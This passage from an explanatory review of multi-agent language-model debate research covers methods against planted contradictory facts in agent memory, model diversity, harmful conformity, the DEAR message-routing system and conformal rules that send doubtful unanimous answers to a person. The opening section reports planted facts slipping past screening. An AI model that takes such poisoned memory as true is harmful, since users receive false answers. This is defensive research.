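| Favour trusted facts in the search | −0.059 | −0.065 |
| Rank current and newer facts first | +0.001 | −0.004 |

Showing the conflicting facts was the only thing that helped. With the higher limit, screening and using the facts' origins lowered F1 by more than chance would easily explain.

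The screening failed because it treated new facts as reliable when they fitted what was already in memory. The planted facts always used familiar names, while only 53% of the right answers did. Screening therefore rejected only 3 of the planted facts, but it marked older facts as out of date 123 times, including true ones. Screening made no clear difference in another version of the system that had all the other mechanisms switched on.

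Giving the agents the whole conversation worked better than any memory. It scored 0.609 on a set where about half the questions had a planted contradiction, but it used about thirteen times as many model tokens. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, showing the agents both conflicting facts raised F1 by 0.111 when a contradiction reached them, but there was no clear gain across all the questions.

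### Different models start further apart

Agents can also disagree because they are different models. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) tested this on two policy questions with no correct answer, one about child welfare and one about housing. Three agents each argued for one option. Seven evaluators, each assigned a point of view such as safety or simplicity, then read the debate and ranked the options. In some runs every agent was a copy of Mistral-7B, and in others the evaluators were seven different models of similar size.

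Sela measured how far the evaluators' first choices coincided. If the most popular option gets *v* of the seven votes, the concentration is

*C* = (*v* − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3)

which is 100% when all seven agree and 14.3% for a 3–2–2 split, the most even one possible. Using different models lowered the average from 70.9% to 46.1% on child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% on housing. In votes, the largest group shrank from about 5.6 evaluators to 4.5, and from 4.5 to 3.4.

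Some of the original agreement may have been specific to Mistral, whose copies chose public housing in 23 of 25 runs. Copies of another model might have been more divided. The evaluators also never saw each other's rankings, so the result shows that different models disagree more at the start, but not that they would keep disagreeing in a discussion.

In an earlier version of the system, Sela showed the evaluators each other's criticisms, and they switched to whichever option nobody had criticised, typically one that none of them had chosen at first. Even a single relevant counterargument could make these small models change their choice.

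Favouring the best arguments can also reduce diversity. Claude Sonnet 4 rated how well each evaluator's reasoning fitted its assigned point of view, and Sela gave higher-rated evaluators more weight. Concentration fell further on child welfare, to 40.8%, but rose to 26.6% on housing, where the two highest-rated points of view both favoured deregulation.

### When a weaker model joins

On questions with a correct answer, a different model may only add different mistakes. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had groups of three debate for two rounds, using GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. The table shows the accuracy of the group's vote before and after debate on common-sense questions, general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

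| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6% | 61.6 → 57.8% | 87.6 → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2% | 51.8 → 43.6% | 82.6 → 75.8% |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4% | 65.0 → 68.0% | 88.4 → 92.8% |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4% | 57.8 → 63.4% | 86.8 → 90.2% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 74.8% | 82.6% | 93.2% |

A group of two Llama agents and one weaker Mistral agent lost 6.8 to 8.2 percentage points during the debate, even though the Llama agents were the majority. Mistral's presence explains only about half of that loss, because three Llama agents lost 3.4 to 4.4 points. The groups with one GPT-4o mini agent improved on MMLU and GSM8K, so mixing models did not always hurt. But none of the mixed groups in the table did better than GPT-4o mini alone, so anyone who knew which model was strongest would have done better to use only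 that one.

Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. This didn't clearly reduce how often the agents abandoned right answers, and in many cases they abandoned them more often.

Other mixtures of models have done much better. In *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026), three copies of Qwen3-8B scored 40.0% on hard science questions after an ordinary debate, and 40.7% when given different personas. A group of Qwen3-8B and two other small models scored 57.3%. The comparison doesn't include the other two models' scores when they answered alone, so the group may have scored higher because one of them was better at these questions.

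### Deciding which agents read each other

Wu and colleagues focus on a system called DEAR, which measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are after each round. A small trained network then decides whose messages each agent will see next, and another adjusts how random each agent's writing will be. Training rewards the networks when the group's final answer is right and leaves the language models unchanged.

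In one debate, a note about a physics diagram contained the factor 1/(4π)⁶, and the agents had to say how many loops the diagram had. Each loop normally contributes 1/(4π)², so the answer is three. One agent got this right, and the other two answered six. For one round, DEAR hid the two wrong agents' messages from the correct agent but let both of them read its argument. One switched to three in that round and the other in the next.

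Wu and colleagues measured what happened when one of three agents disagreed with the other two. Harmful conformity means the lone agent gives up a right answer for the majority's wrong one, and beneficial correction means it gives up a wrong answer for the majority's right one. The table shows the results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

| Method | Harmful conformity | Beneficial correction | Final accuracy |
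|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without debate | – | – | 74.0% |
| Ordinary debate | 41.7% | 79.3% | 68.8% |
| Agents told to reason in different ways | 26.7% | 45.5% | 72.0% |
| Messages filtered by stated confidence | 20.8% | 68.3% | 70.8% |
| Messages filtered by how predictable their text is | 31.0% | 78.9% | 73.0% |
| DEAR | 18.3% | 86.7% | 80.8% |

Telling agents to reason in different ways protected more right answers than ordinary debate did, but it also blocked many good corrections. Counting only the right answers that agents abandoned would miss those blocked corrections. Sela asked evaluators to reread their own reasoning, and none changed its vote in 10 runs. Rereading would look perfect by the same count, even if some of those votes should have changed.

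Neither rate shows directly whether a debate improves the group's answer, because a lone agent that gives in doesn't change the result of the vote. Protecting that agent only delays agreement unless the others read its argument and reconsider, as they did in the physics debate.

Final accuracy is a better test, and of the five debate methods in the table, only DEAR did better overall than voting without debate. Averaged over four sets of maths questions, DEAR scored 72.3%, against 65.2% for voting and 65.3% for ordinary debate. On four non-maths sets, it scored 73.7%, against 68.2% for voting and 65.5% for ordinary debate. It used about a third as many tokens as ordinary debate, but more than twice as many as voting.

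It is less clear how DEAR achieves this, because similar wording doesn't show which answer is right. The network can also tell the agents apart, so it may have learned which personas tend to be reliable. Some of what it learns seems specific to the type of question. With GPT-4o mini, DEAR scored 83.5% on TruthfulQA after training on science questions and 76.0% after training on maths, compared with 72.0% for ordinary debate. Wu and colleagues don't report how many cases the two rates are based on, and wrong majorities must have been rare on the easier tests.

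### Discussing together, acting separately

Some tasks don't require agents to agree. In Wu and Ito (2025), *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, each agent steered a drone over a 10 × 10 grid where disasters broke out and moved. After discussing where help was needed, the agents either voted on one square and all flew there, or each chose its own. Drones reached 67.9% of the disaster squares after a vote and 95.2% when each agent chose for itself.

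The voting rule was bound to do badly because it sent every drone to the same place. Even drones that moved at random reached 75.4%. Agents that chose their own squares without talking reached 84.3%, which is a fairer baseline. Discussion therefore added about 11 percentage points when the agents could still act differently.

Coverage was highest when the drones flew, on average, about 2 to 3.5 squares from the most popular target. It was lower when they all went to the same square and when they spread out further. Wu and Ito take this as evidence that moderate disagreement works best, though the ideal distance probably depends on how far apart the disasters are.

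This approach suits work that agents can divide. In Yao and colleagues' negotiation game, by contrast, an agent that departed from the agreed plan could leave both sides with nothing. A debate about a factual question also has to end with one answer, so someone has to decide when to accept it.

### Why agreement is an unsafe signal to stop

Stopping a debate as soon as all the agents agree is a common way to save time, but it is risky because they may agree on a wrong answer. In Wang and colleagues' debates, the models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions and ended up unanimously wrong on 469 of them (23.9%). On more than a hundred other questions, they agreed on a wrong answer from the start.

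Running every round would not solve this, because Wang and colleagues counted the 469 after the last round. The mistake is treating agreement as proof that the answer is right. Outside checks, such as the tests Shu ran on programs, can catch some of these errors. Exam questions have no such check, so Wang and colleagues used the models' stated probabilities to decide when to ask a person.

Their method, called conformal prediction, first sets a threshold using *n* questions with known answers:

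1. Average the three models' probabilities for each option.
2. For each question, calculate *s* = 1 − the average probability of the right answer.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and let *q* be the one in position 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new question, keep every option with an average probability of at least 1 − *q*.

If one option remains, the system gives that answer. If several remain, it sends them to a person. If none remain, a person reviews the whole question.

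The right answer will be among the remaining options at least 95% of the time if the new questions resemble the old ones. This is because the new question's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than *q*. This doesn't mean that a single remaining option is right 95% of the time.

After the last round, the rule flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers and 31.9% of the unanimous right ones by leaving more than one option. A person would have to review about 1,575 of the 4,020 unanimous answers, of which about 1,095 would be right. The error rate among answers given without review would fall from 14.6% to about 4.3%.

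The share of questions the system could answer without a person varied greatly by subject. In law, the models gave some right answers so little probability that the rule had to keep any option above 0.3%, which left an average of 6.9 of the 10 options. When the system stopped at the first round with only one option left, it answered 6.2% of the law questions without a person. In maths it answered 98.2%, but the rule caught only 4 of the 35 unanimous wrong answers, because the models were usually confident even when they were wrong.

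Stopping at the first round with one option left also voids the 95% guarantee, which holds only for a round chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues' simpler cut-off, an average probability of 95%, caught nearly as many wrong answers and flagged fewer right ones. The conformal rule adds the guarantee and a list of the remaining options, although in law that list is too long to save a reviewer much work.
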